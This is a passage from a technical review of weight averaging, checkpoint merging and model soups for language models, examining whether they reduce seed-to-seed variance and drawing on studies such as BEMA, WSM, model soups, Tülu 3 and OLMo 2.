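In short runs, the correction increases variance across reruns. With aT = 1 in the table, the corrected average has a variance of 2.0, compared with 0.86 for the latest weights, though its total error is still far smaller. The variance rises because the correction extrapolates a long way from little evidence, which magnifies the noise. A developer who mainly wants repeatable results may therefore prefer a different average from a developer who wants the best expected model.

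For a real network, the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large to store. Block and Zhang replace it with a single number that changes over time. Their practical method, the bias-corrected exponential moving average (BEMA), keeps an ordinary EMA and adds a share of the distance from the starting weights:

`μ_t = (1 − β_t) · μ_(t−1) + β_t · θ_t`

`BEMA_t = μ_t + α_t · (θ_t − θ_0)`

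Here β_t sets how quickly the EMA takes in new weights, and α_t sets the strength of the correction. The defaults are β_t = (10 + t)^(−0.5) and α_t = (10 + t)^(−0.2), so both shrink as training goes on. The method needs a copy of the starting weights as well as the running average. The developer can compute the corrected average from saved checkpoints, without changing the training run.

### BEMA in supervised fine-tuning

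Block and Zhang tested BEMA mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it on the SFT data from Tülu 3, about 930,000 examples after filtering, for two passes with a batch size of 256, or roughly 7,300 steps. They kept the learning rate constant at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and updated the averages every 400 steps, so each final average drew on about 18 sets of weights.

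They scored the models on 64 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, 128 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 64 questions from each of the 14 high-school subjects in the knowledge test MMLU. The models wrote 50 answers to every question, which makes the prediction noise small, but the data noise on 64 questions can still be as large as 6 points. The data noise matters less for comparisons between methods, because every method was tested on the same questions.

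The ordinary EMA improved more slowly than plain training at first but ended with a lower held-out loss. Block and Zhang suggest that the lag may have helped by acting like early stopping, since the average stays closer to the base model. BEMA reached higher peak accuracy than either method on BoolQ and GSM8K, and it reached any given accuracy in fewer steps. Its advantage remained when Block and Zhang doubled the batch size to 512. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of final scores.

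The correction can also be too strong. When Block and Zhang changed the exponent in α_t from −0.2 to −0.1, which makes the correction larger, performance on BoolQ collapsed. They think the quadratic approximation had probably failed. The settings with the best benchmark scores also had clearly higher loss than some others. Frequent updates sped up training but sometimes led to overfitting.

On two other small models, Google's Gemma3-1B and Meta's Llama3.2-1B, BEMA lowered the loss, but plain training beat both averages in several benchmark comparisons, especially with Llama. Block and Zhang point out that even after fine-tuning, these models often failed to put their answers in the requested format, so the benchmarks may not have suited the models.

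It is also unclear how much of BEMA's gain comes from averaging. Block and Zhang ran a version with the averaging switched off, which leaves

`θ_t + α_t · (θ_t − θ_0)`

This model moves further in the direction that fine-tuning has already taken, without any averaging. It still did considerably better than plain training on BoolQ, particularly for Gemma. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a larger effective step away from the base model, which would not make the outcome less dependent on the seed.

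Block and Zhang reran each experiment twice with different seeds to check that their results were robust, but they don't report the spread between seeds. Their evidence supports the claim that their method makes training smoother and faster, and that it raises the score on at least one model. Several of their comparisons use the best score from any point in training, and this selection somewhat inflates the results for every method.

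### Smoother scores in pre-training

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, examined how much benchmark scores fluctuate without intervention. They used seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores kept rising and falling until the end of training in all nine task categories except machine translation. The models' answers to individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong. Larger models were not consistently steadier.

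The 13-billion-parameter model's overall score averaged 47.7 points over the last fifth of the checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Scores in single categories fluctuated more, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions. A developer who stopped this run a few thousand steps earlier or later could easily have reported a different result.

Nishida and colleagues then averaged the weights of the latest 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints. They compared this with an ensemble of the same checkpoints voting on each answer. Voting works only for tasks with a fixed set of options. Both methods steadied the scores and raised the mean in many categories, and the effects generally grew with the number of checkpoints. With one of these numbers of checkpoints, weight averaging raised the overall mean to 48.3 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.4. Averaging tended to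 raise mean scores more than voting did, while voting made answers to individual questions steadier.

Nishida and colleagues explain the smoothing by assuming that the score changes almost linearly over the small distance between neighbouring checkpoints. The averaged model's score should then be close to the mean of its members' scores. This explains why scores become steadier but not why their mean rises. The earlier curvature argument fits that rise better.

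Their measure of stability needs some care. It is the mean absolute change in score between one checkpoint and the next. With a window of 20, neighbouring averages share 19 of their 20 members, so they are bound to look alike. Under the linear assumption, the change from one average to the next is

`(newest score − score that drops out) / 20`

If the checkpoints' scores differed only by independent noise, the moving average would make step-to-step changes 20 times smaller but shrink the error of each average only by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. A moving average can therefore look much more precise than it is. The standard deviation fell less, from 0.6 to 0.4, though part of the remaining spread probably reflects real improvement during the last fifth of training.

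Wang and colleagues, whose *MaP* method merges recent checkpoints for evaluation only, instead measured stability with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of checkpoints and measures how consistently the later one scores higher. It equals 1 if scores always rise and is near 0 if they go up and down at random. Merging the latest four checkpoints raised τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks. It rose from 0.24 to 0.75 on the reading test RACE but only from 0.33 to 0.34 on GSM8K, and it fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU.

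The mean τ over the 14 benchmarks improved from 0.32 without merging to 0.49 with four checkpoints and 0.58 with eight, but fell to 0.51 with twelve. A twelve-checkpoint window leaves fewer complete averages from the same stretch of training, so the drop may be due to chance.

The full MaP method also replaces single answers with Pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. For a 1-billion-parameter model, merging alone raised the mean τ on four mathematics and coding tests from 0.64 to 0.79, and the full method raised it to 0.80. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. On the coding test HumanEval, τ was originally 0.13 (95% interval −0.31 to 0.57) and rose to 0.49 with the full method (95% interval 0 to 0.89).

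Wang and colleagues also tested whether scores before fine-tuning predict scores afterwards. They put 12 small models through the same SFT process and counted how many pairs of models changed order. When the models were scored on single answers, half of the pairs changed order, so the earlier ranking predicted the later one no better than chance. With Pass@16, the share fell to 23%. This improvement came from the change in scoring, without any merging.

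*MaP* describes merging as reducing "inter-run variance", but the experiment behind that phrase cannot show whether merging makes runs with different seeds more alike. Wang and colleagues trained one model each on mathematics, code and general-knowledge data, so the models were supposed to differ, and each kind of data had only one run. Merging smoothed the three curves and made it easier to see which model was best at what.

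### Averaging as learning-rate decay after the fact

The noisy quadratic model offers two ways to get below the noise floor, averaging and a lower learning rate. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, show how closely the two are related. Suppose a model starts at θ_0 and makes three updates, g_1, g_2 and g_3, with a checkpoint after each. Since each checkpoint is the starting point minus all the updates so far, the equal average is

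`(θ_0 + θ_1 + θ_2 + θ_3) / 4 = θ_0 − (¾ g_1 + ½ g_2 + ¼ g_3)`

In the average, the first update counts for three quarters of its original size, the second for half and the third for a quarter. A linearly falling learning rate would scale the same updates in the same way, and other decay curves correspond to other weightings of the checkpoints. The algebra is exact, but the match with real decay is approximate because a model trained with smaller steps would have reached different weights and computed different gradients.

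Tian and colleagues tested the idea on a model with 16.3 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of which are active per token. They started from a checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and trained two copies of it for another 400 billion tokens each, using high-quality data. They decayed the learning rate for one copy and kept it constant for the other, then merged checkpoints saved every 25 billion tokens from the constant-rate run. The best merged model averaged 63.95 points across the benchmarks, compared with 62.67 for the best model from the decay run.

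They then applied identical supervised fine-tuning to both kinds of base model. The merged base still scored higher, with 64.07 points against 62.90 for the decayed one, so merging at the end of pre-training can still matter after fine-tuning. But Tian and colleagues compare the best-scoring checkpoint of each kind and report no repeats with other seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap of about 1.2 points would remain in new runs.

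They also varied how many checkpoints they merged within a fixed window of 80 billion tokens.

| Checkpoints merged | Spacing (billion tokens) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60.33 |
| 2 | 40 | 62.77 |
| 4 | 20 | 63.36 |
| 8 | 10 | 63.78 |
| 16 | 5 | 63.63 |

Most of the gain came from adding the second checkpoint, and going from 8 checkpoints to 16 added nothing, as expected when neighbouring checkpoints share much of their noise. Window length mattered more than the number of checkpoints in the window, although very long windows also brought diminishing gains. An equal average (63.95) beat an EMA (63.01) and scored about the same as a weighting designed to imitate a square-root-shaped decay (64.06).

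If averaging and decay remove the same noise, using both should add little. Tian and colleagues tried merging checkpoints from within a decay run, and decaying the learning rate after a merge. Neither improved the final result. The merged model that went through further decay was ahead at first, but its advantage disappeared as training continued.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the same effect at a much larger scale. The model has 120 billion parameters, uses about 12 billion per token, and trained on 25 trillion tokens. The learning rate stayed at its peak until 20 trillion tokens and then fell to a hundredth of that value. NVIDIA saved checkpoints about 25 billion tokens apart and merged them over windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens. While the learning rate was constant, the best merge averaged 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint across 12 benchmarks. This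 advantage shrank as the learning rate fell and had almost disappeared by the end of training.

NVIDIA chose the best-scoring of the three merges each time, which somewhat inflates the 2 to 4 point advantage. Selection alone seems unlikely to explain the advantage, though, because it shrinks as the learning rate falls. NVIDIA used merging mainly to estimate how good the model would be after learning-rate decay without running the decay, and estimates that this could save the equivalent of about 16% of the pre-training computation.

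Merging also had limits as a replacement for decay. On a smaller 30-billion-parameter model, merges that imitated a short decay of about 500 billion tokens beat the actual decay, as Tian and colleagues had found, but merges that imitated decays of 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens did not. NVIDIA still chose a merge of checkpoints spanning 500 billion tokens as the base model for post-training, even though it had also run the full decay.

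There may be little noise left to remove once the learning rate is very low. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose learning rate fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ over 5 trillion tokens. Droste and colleagues trained it for another 1.6 trillion tokens at 10⁻⁵ and then let the rate fall to zero. This final decay did not clearly improve benchmark results, and they discarded its checkpoints. They were testing decay, but if averaging has the same effect, it would probably have helped little at that point either.

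### From pre-training to a short fine-tuning run

The large gains in pre-training come from runs with a high, constant learning rate. Many fine-tuning recipes instead decay the rate to zero or nearly zero. The steps become so small that the last few checkpoints are nearly identical, and averaging them gives almost the same model as the final one. A developer who follows such a recipe should expect to gain much less than 2 to 4 points from averaging them.

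Block and Zhang provide the most direct evidence on this, and it favours averaging somewhat more. They repeated their fine-tuning runs with the learning rate falling to zero or to 30% of its peak, and both EMA and BEMA still improved on plain training. But the best results came from BEMA with a constant learning rate, which again suggests that averaging works largely as a substitute for decay. The gains that remained after decay may also come from effects other than noise reduction. Both averages started at the base model, so EMA kept the weights closer to it, while BEMA's correction moved them further away. Averaging only the last few checkpoints would have neither effect.

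Short runs pose a second difficulty because their checkpoints have little time to become independent. In the noisy quadratic model, how much the influence of earlier steps fades depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. NVIDIA's checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart at a learning rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. At Block and Zhang's rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the same fading would take 15,000 steps, about twice the length of their run. This comparison is rough because it assumes equal curvature and ignores how the optimiser rescales gradients, but it suggests that the checkpoints of a typical fine-tuning run share most of their noise. Chance effects of early data order would then persist to the end and act like a run offset.

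A smooth fine-tuning curve is therefore weak evidence that a new seed would give a similar model. Averaging may still be worthwhile when the learning rate stays high, when neighbouring checkpoints have clearly different scores, or when the main aim is a higher mean. Reinforcement learning could behave differently from SFT, a question Block and Zhang leave for future work.

Anyone who has trained several seeds and kept the checkpoints could make the missing measurement without further training. They could average the last few checkpoints within each run, score the averages and the final checkpoints on the same questions, and compare how much each set of scores varies across seeds. With the two or three seeds that most studies use, though, the comparison would detect only a very large change in spread.

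## Experiments that average separately fine-tuned models

Averaging models fine-tuned with different seeds should reduce the offset that each seed introduces, unlike averaging checkpoints from one run. But most experiments only compare the score of the averaged model, or soup, with those of its members. This can show that a soup is better than a typical run, but measuring how much soups vary requires several soups that share no members.

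### The original model soups

Wortsman and colleagues produced their 72 versions of CLIP by choosing the learning rate, training length, weight decay, label smoothing and image augmentation at random. Their uniform soup gives all 72 models equal weight. The greedy soup takes more steps:

1. Set aside some labelled data. Wortsman and colleagues used about 2% of the ImageNet training set.
2. Score every model on these data and sort the models from best to worst.
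3. Start the soup with the best model.
4. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if accuracy on the held-out data does not fall.
5. Repeat step 4 until every model has had a turn.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on five altered tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

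The greedy soup kept only 5 of the 72 models. The uniform soup averaged all 72, including the weak ones, and fell below the best single model on ImageNet, although it did best on the altered tests. In a second experiment with 58 versions of a much larger image model, ViT-G, the greedy soup kept 14 and reached 90.94%, against 90.72% for the model with the best held-out score. On four text classification tasks, with 32 fine-tuned models for each, the greedy soup's gain over the best single model ranged from 0 to 0.7 points for BERT and from 0.1 to 1.4 for T5, another early language model.

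The models in these soups differed in their training settings as well as their seeds, so the results can't show how much averaging would help models that differ only in seed. It might well help less, because Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two models helped more when the angle between their fine-tuning updates was wider, and that varying the settings allowed wider angles.

The greedy recipe also involves selection. It starts with the top-scoring model and tests each addition on the same held-out data, so its score on those data can never be lower than the best single model's, even if all the models are equally good. Wortsman and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting accuracy on separate test images, but it remains when a developer builds a greedy soup on a benchmark and publishes the score on that same benchmark.

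The ViT-G experiment also combined averaging within and across runs. Wortsman and colleagues kept a fast and a slow exponential moving average of each run's weights. The slow average generally gave the best single models, but soups and ensembles did better on held-out data with the fast one. Perhaps the slow average had already removed some of the variation that soups benefit from.

*Model soups* tested whether the order of the models mattered by repeating the greedy procedure on the 72 CLIP models in three random orders. Accuracy averaged 80.79% and varied by only about 0.05 points, but all three soups drew on the same 72 runs. The paper also averaged models that differed only in seed, using 20 CLIP models in one experiment and up to five models in another. Averaging raised accuracy in both, but each experiment made only one series of soups, so the spread between independent soups remains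 unknown.

### Four seeds of one recipe

*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P, November 2026) tested seed soups directly. The model, Laya, has 421 million parameters. It reads a text and a multiple-choice question in a single pass and picks an option without generating text. Fine-tuning takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card, so the Intel team could evaluate 156 models, most of them merges.

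The team trained four versions of Laya, each with a different random seed, on 2,818 synthetic cases that a language model had written and labelled. The four models scored 92.6%, 92.6%, 92.3% and 91.0% on 743 held-out English questions. The team then tested all 11 possible soups, which are averages of two or more of the models.

| Members in the soup | Number of soups | Average gain over members (points) | 95% interval |
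|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +0.4 | −0.2 to +0.9 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.8 | 0.0 to +1.6 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.6 to +1.3 |

The soups share members, so the 11 results are far from independent. Khan and colleagues conclude that averaging seeds does no harm and brings no measurable gain, though with 743 questions they could easily miss a gain of less than a point. With a different recipe, which rewrote some of the option names in the training data, soups of two seeds gained 1.1 points over their members (95% interval 0.6 to 1.7), and all three beat the best single seed. The study reports many such intervals without correcting for their number, so this is only weak evidence that some recipes benefit more from averaging than others.

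Averaging had a clearer effect on individual answers than on accuracy. Two seeds of the plain recipe disagreed on 9.5% of 1,065 test decisions. A soup of two differed from each of its members on 5.2%, and the soup of four differed from its members on 6.5%. The study's full results also allow a comparison with a seed outside the soup, which is more informative because a soup resembles its members. The other three seeds disagreed with the first on 9.0% of decisions on average, soups of two of those three seeds on 8.2%, and the soup of all three on 7.7%.

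Averaging three runs therefore brought the model only slightly closer to a fourth. In theory, the effect should be modest, because averaging the other runs does not remove the fourth run's own offset. If the offsets are independent, replacing a single run with an average of three reduces the expected squared distance to a new run by only a third.

Khan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much independent soups vary, which they do not report themselves. Four seeds can be split into two separate pairs in three ways, and the resulting soups scored 92.7 and 91.9, 92.6 and 92.5, and 92.2 and 93.0. Half the squared difference between two independent scores estimates their variance. Averaging the three estimates and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for soups of two, compared with 0.8 for single seeds. The same calculation works for the other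 tests. The last column gives the standard deviation that theory predicts if scores are linear in the weights, which is the single-seed figure divided by √2.

| Test | Items | Single seeds (points) | Soups of two (points) | Predicted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy | 743 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multilingual questions | 322 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Misleading option names | 951 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
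| Human-resources requests | 273 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Texts with injected instructions | 106 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Texts padded with filler | 106 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The spread fell on five of the six tests, roughly as predicted. But every row depends on the same four models, which are too few to rule out that the true reduction is zero. The table also shows that seeds with similar general accuracy can differ widely on other tests. The four models were within 1.6 points on general accuracy, but they ranged from 32.7% to 44.8% with misleading option names and from 58.8% to 73.0% with filler text. The plain recipe had not trained them for either situation.

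The team also tested nine points on the line between the first two seeds to look for a barrier. Both models scored 92.6%, and the lowest point in between scored 91.9%, a barrier of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.5). That is about five questions, and picking the lowest of nine points tends to exaggerate a dip. The barrier is well below the 2 points that Frankle and colleagues accepted as linear connectivity. The lowest point lay a tenth of the way along the line, while the midpoint, which is the soup, scored 92.7%, so a small barrier elsewhere on the line need not harm the average.

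Across 22 lines between various models, barriers were not higher when the models were farther apart, which fits the earlier finding that distance is a poor predictor of barriers in fine-tuned language models. The training method may matter more. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) presents CoTo, a progressive method for training LoRA adapters, and tests it by interpolating between two adapters trained with different seeds. Performance along the line was higher and flatter with CoTo than with ordinary training.

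Fine-tuning updates to Laya's weights from different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.42. If each update consists of a shared part and an independent seed-specific part, the shared part accounts for about 42% of its squared length and the seed-specific part for the other 58%. A soup of four models removes three quarters of the seed-specific variance, but general accuracy hardly changed, so most of that variance probably lies in directions that affect few answers.

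These results come from one small model that never generates text. The training data are synthetic, and most of the test questions came from the same generator. In a language model that writes long answers, small differences between seeds can compound, so averaging might help more, or the model might vary in ways that a multiple-choice test would miss.

### Merged models vary too

Khan and colleagues also merged four specialists, each fine-tuned with extra data for one skill: handling misleading option names, sorting human-resources requests, resisting injected instructions or coping with long texts. They measured how much of each specialist's improvement over the plain model survived:

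`gain kept = (merged score − plain score) / (specialist score − plain score)`

The average of all four specialists kept 52% of the gains. The team then replaced the option-name specialist with versions trained with two other seeds and left everything else unchanged. The share was 55% with one seed and 46% with the other, a range of about 8 points before rounding. When the team added the four full updates together instead of averaging them, the share ranged from 42% to 66%, or about 23 points before rounding. General accuracy also fell by 6.3 to 10.1 points, depending on the seed. The team had predicted that changing the seed would move the share by less than 5 points.

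These ranges are for the share of the gain, not accuracy, and small changes in accuracy shift that share a lot. The injection specialist answered only nine more of its 106 questions correctly than the plain model did, so one changed answer moves the four-skill average by almost 3 points, and three could account for the whole 8-point range. However, only one of the four specialists changed, and retraining all four and the plain model would probably make the merge vary more.

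*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) comes closer to repeating a whole merging procedure on a model that generates text. The study trained several LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, each on different preference data, and merged them. It then retrained every adapter with two more seeds and merged each new set. The model always gave its most likely answer.

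On MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several pieces of information, the merged model's score varied by 3.0 points across the three seeds with one merging method and by 3.3 with another. For both methods, the average score on four knowledge tests differed by only about 0.1 points between seeds 42 and 100. The two methods' MuSiQue scores rose and fell together, and the difference between them had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points. A team comparing two merging methods should therefore apply both to the same runs.

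The study shows that a merge of four adapters can still vary by 3 points. It compares only merged models, so it can't show whether merging reduced the variation. The adapters were also meant to differ from one another, so the study did not test averaging models that differ only in their random seed.

Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter language model to rank search results, fine-tuned it four times with the same recipe and released the average of the four models. They scored rankings with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant results are near the top of the first ten. Scores varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.001 for benchmark averages and 0.003 for individual datasets. Lin and colleagues evaluated only one averaged model, so they did not measure how much averaging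 reduces this variation, but few users would notice even if it were halved.

### Merging to combine skills

Teams that build language models often merge them for purposes other than reducing variance. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (Radhakrishna, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model from the software company ServiceNow, built with both checkpoint averaging and model merging. After continued pre-training, the team averaged three equally spaced checkpoints from one run, which can reduce within-run noise. Later merges were meant to balance the model's skills.

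During supervised fine-tuning, they found that learning many tasks together held back performance on some of them. They therefore trained model A on a balanced set of about a million examples and model B on 200,000 examples with extra mathematics. Model D came from further reinforcement learning on A, and models F and G from reinforcement learning on a merged model, E. The merges were

`C = ½A + ½B`

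`E = ½C + ½D`

`final = 0.3E + 0.3F + 0.4G`

F and G had improved at calling software functions and answering questions from company documents, but had become slightly worse at competition mathematics. The last merge was a compromise between these gains and that loss. Since F and G both started from E, the final model equals E plus 30% of F's change from E and 40% of G's.

In a seed soup, every difference between members is unwanted. The differences between A and B include the skills that the team wanted to combine, and averaging dilutes these along with the noise. These merges are also inefficient at removing noise because the models descend from one another. D contains everything that training gave A, so E can be rewritten as

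`E = ¾A + ¼B + ½(D − A)`

Three quarters of A's seed offset therefore remains in E and passes to the final model. If A and B have independent offsets with equal variance, E keeps (¾)² + (¼)², or 62.5%, of a single model's offset variance, before counting any noise from reinforcement learning. An equal mix of two independent runs of the same recipe would keep 50%.

Radhakrishna and colleagues report that training specialist models and merging them raised scores by more than 7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and more than 5% on a function-calling test. This supports merging as a way to combine skills. They do not report repeating the training and merging with new seeds, so the effect on run-to-run variance is unknown.

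It is also unclear whether merging combines skills better than training on all the data together. In Laya, joint training kept 120% of the specialists' gains with one seed and 116% with another, while averaging kept 52%. That conflicts with the interference that Radhakrishna and colleagues saw, but Laya is a much smaller model and its tasks are closely related. Merging does let a team add a new specialist without retraining on everything.

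Hitit and colleagues tested merging in a less controlled setting, using 12 publicly shared fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged random subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 versions, as well as all 12, and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their starting model, and the average fine-tuned model scored 1.1 points below it. The most reliable merging method was Task Arithmetic, which in this setting effectively averages the fine-tuning updates. Its merges of four models scored 0.5 points above the starting model on average, and its merges of all 12 scored 1.0 points above. Merges of all 12 with Iso-C, a more elaborate method, scored 5.4 points below the starting model.

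A likely explanation is that each fine-tuned model had lost some general ability in a different way, and averaging cancelled much of the damage. Hitit and colleagues also report that merges of four or more models usually beat the best single fine-tuned model, but that comparison is harder to trust. In their results, 75% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen versions beat the version listed as the best, which is impossible if both comparisons use the same scores.

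They repeated the merging step with 15 random subsets at each size from 2 to 10 and plotted the spread. Because they did not retrain the models, the spread measures only how much the choice of models matters. The larger subsets also overlap heavily. Any two subsets of 10 from a pool of 12 share at least eight models, so their merges would score similarly even if merging had no stabilising effect.

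### Reward models and safety tests

Averaging might be particularly useful for reward models, which score a language model's answers during preference training. The language model can learn to exploit its reward model's mistakes, including any caused by the reward model's seed. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues proposed fine-tuning several reward models from a shared starting point and averaging their weights. As with other soups, this should shrink only the mistakes that the reward models do not share. Testing whether this makes the final language model more consistent would require building several independent reward soups, training a language model against each and comparing the results.

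Safety behaviour needs its own tests because a benchmark average can hide large changes in it. One of the Llama pools that Hitit and colleagues merged contained a version tuned for safety and another altered to stop refusing requests. None of the 16 benchmarks measures refusals, so a one-point improvement does not show which behaviour the merged model kept. Laya's test with injected instructions is the closest thing to a safety result for seed soups. Single seeds ranged from 84.9% to 88.7%, and soups of two ranged from 85.8% to 86.8%. This is weak evidence that soups are steadier, because the test has only 106 questions and the ranges span four answers for single seeds and one for soups.

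Three searches of recent preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that built several independent seed soups of a generative language model and measured how much they varied. None of the searches looked specifically for safety tests, so such a study may exist. The Allen Institute for AI has used seed soups to build its own models, but showing that soups reduce variance would take many more runs than building one soup.

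If scores are normally distributed and a soup of four models has a quarter of the variance of a single run, a study would need about 14 independent soups, or 56 fine-tuning runs, for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5% significance level. The same 56 runs could also serve as the single runs for comparison. At five minutes per run, Laya's developers could train them all in under five hours.

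## What the Tülu and OLMo teams did and reported

The Allen Institute for AI has used seed soups, checkpoint averages and best-of-n selection while building its models. Its Tülu 3 recipe post-trains Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, while the institute trained the OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 families from scratch. The teams were trying to build good models rather than study variance, so their reports include only a handful of seeds at one stage and a single soup at another. But they cover text-generating models of up to 70 billion parameters, which few of the controlled experiments do.

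### Tülu 3: eight fine-tuning runs

Lambert and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning with five seeds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three on the 70-billion-parameter model. They then averaged the weights of some of these runs and reported the best soup at each size. Each score below is the mean of 12 benchmarks that the team consulted during development.

| | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
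| Single seeds | 59.9, 60.1, 59.8, 59.8, 59.8 | 71.8, 70.0, 72.6 |
| Mean of the seeds | 59.9 | 71.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Best soup (two seeds) | 60.2 | 72.5 |
| Mean of that soup's members | 60.0 | 71.3 |

The spread is about ten times as large for the bigger model. Eight runs is a small sample, but if the scores are normally distributed and the true spreads are equal, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The cause is unclear. The 70B runs used the lower learning rate, which would normally make them more alike.

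The 8B runs scored almost the same. Two of the 12 benchmarks, HumanEval and HumanEval+, use the same 164 coding problems, so solving one more problem can raise the overall mean by 0.1 points. The range across all five seeds is equivalent to solving about three more problems. The 70B range of 2.6 points equals a total of 31 points across the 12 benchmarks. The overall means do not show whether seed 123 failed badly on one benchmark or did slightly worse on all of them.

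The best 8B soup scored 0.1 points above the best seed and 0.2 above the mean of its two members. The best 70B soup, which combined the best and worst seeds, scored 0.1 points below the best seed but 1.2 above its members' mean. A developer who has already scored every seed gains nothing from that 70B soup. The members' mean is the fairer comparison for a developer who has to choose a method before seeing any scores, and the 70B soup looks much better by that measure.

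However, the "best soup" is itself selected from several possible soups. Five seeds allow 26 equal-weight soups and three seeds allow four, and Lambert and colleagues report only the best one at each size. Another 70B soup may have scored well below 72.5, so these results don't show how a soup chosen in advance would perform.

The team released the best single run at each size because it was about as good as the best soup. They also concluded that multiple training runs are important. A developer can't rely on reusing a good seed at another model size, though, because seed 123 gave the best of the five 8B models and the worst of the three 70B models.

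The seed scores also help in judging the team's choice of training data. When Lambert and colleagues removed one kind of data at a time from the 8B recipe, the mean score fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points. Their baseline was the best of the five seeds, which slightly exaggerates the losses. Measured from the five-seed mean, the losses are 1.0 to 1.9 points, still many times the standard deviation of 0.13. If the altered recipes vary as little across seeds, each kind of data removed probably did improve the score.

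At 70B, four DPO learning rates with one preference dataset gave scores between 71.1 and 72.7, a smaller range than across the three SFT seeds. DPO may vary less between seeds than SFT does, but without repeated DPO runs it is hard to tell whether the learning rate caused the differences in score.

In the final RLVR stage, the team selected checkpoints within runs, evaluating the 8B model every 100 training steps and the 70B model every 40. The checkpoints they released came from before the end of training. For the 8B model, they chose the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH, a set of competition problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6 during this stage, although they did not use GSM8K to choose the checkpoint. Some 8B runs had reached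 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse elsewhere, so the team was partly choosing between skills, not just between lucky and unlucky checkpoints.

### Tülu 3: development and unseen tests

Basing decisions on one set of benchmarks can produce a model that does well on those benchmarks and little else. To check for this, Lambert and colleagues kept a second set of tests that they did not look at during development. It covers the same skills as the first set, except safety.

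They compared the training stages on five pairs of tests, one from each set for each skill.

| Model and stage | Development tests | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8B after SFT | 64.9 | 29.9 |
| 8B after DPO | 68.3 | 31.9 |
| 8B after RLVR | 68.8 | 32.4 |
| 70B after SFT | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| 70B after DPO | 80.5 | 44.4 |
| 70B after RLVR | 80.7 | 44.4 |

The unseen tests are harder, so scores are not comparable between the two columns, but the stages rank in almost the same order in both. The full SFT data mix also had a higher average on both sets than any version that left out one kind of data.

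Individual skills generalised less reliably. Synthetic training examples, including some written for instruction following, raised the 8B model's IFEval score from 53.6 to 72.8, but its score on a new instruction-following test with 52 constraints not in IFEval went from 18.0 to 17.6. The model had apparently learned IFEval's particular constraints. Lambert and colleagues also found overfitting to MATH, which often requires answers in the typesetting language LaTeX. Their models tended to use LaTeX on the unseen mathematics test too, where it sometimes interfered with the reasoning and prevented the scoring program from finding the answer.

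The paper states that the later stages improved coding results on the harder unseen test. This is true of the 70B model, but the 8B model's score fell from 11.5 to 9.5 and then 7.4. Because the test has only 148 problems, that is a drop from 17 solved to 11, which may be due to chance.

These comparisons test the choice of data and training stages, but not the choice of seed. To test the seed choice, the team would need to score the eight SFT runs on the unseen tests, which would require no further training. If seed 456 still led seed 123 by a clear margin at 70B, choosing it would have produced a better model. If the lead disappeared, the choice would mostly have raised the reported score.

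### OLMo 2: averaging mid-training runs

The OLMo 2 team used seed soups at an earlier stage, mid-training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a short stage of training on high-quality text, instructions and mathematics, during which the learning rate falls steadily to zero. The team ran it several times from the same pre-trained weights, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights.

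For the 7B model, the OLMo team averaged three runs of 50 billion tokens each. For the 13B and 32B models, they averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. They found this worked better than averaging only the three shorter runs. The runs averaged for the larger models therefore differed in the amount of mid-training data as well as in random seed.

Before settling on this method, the team tested it on six candidate data mixes, with three 7B runs per mix. The table shows the best single run's score and then the soup's score.

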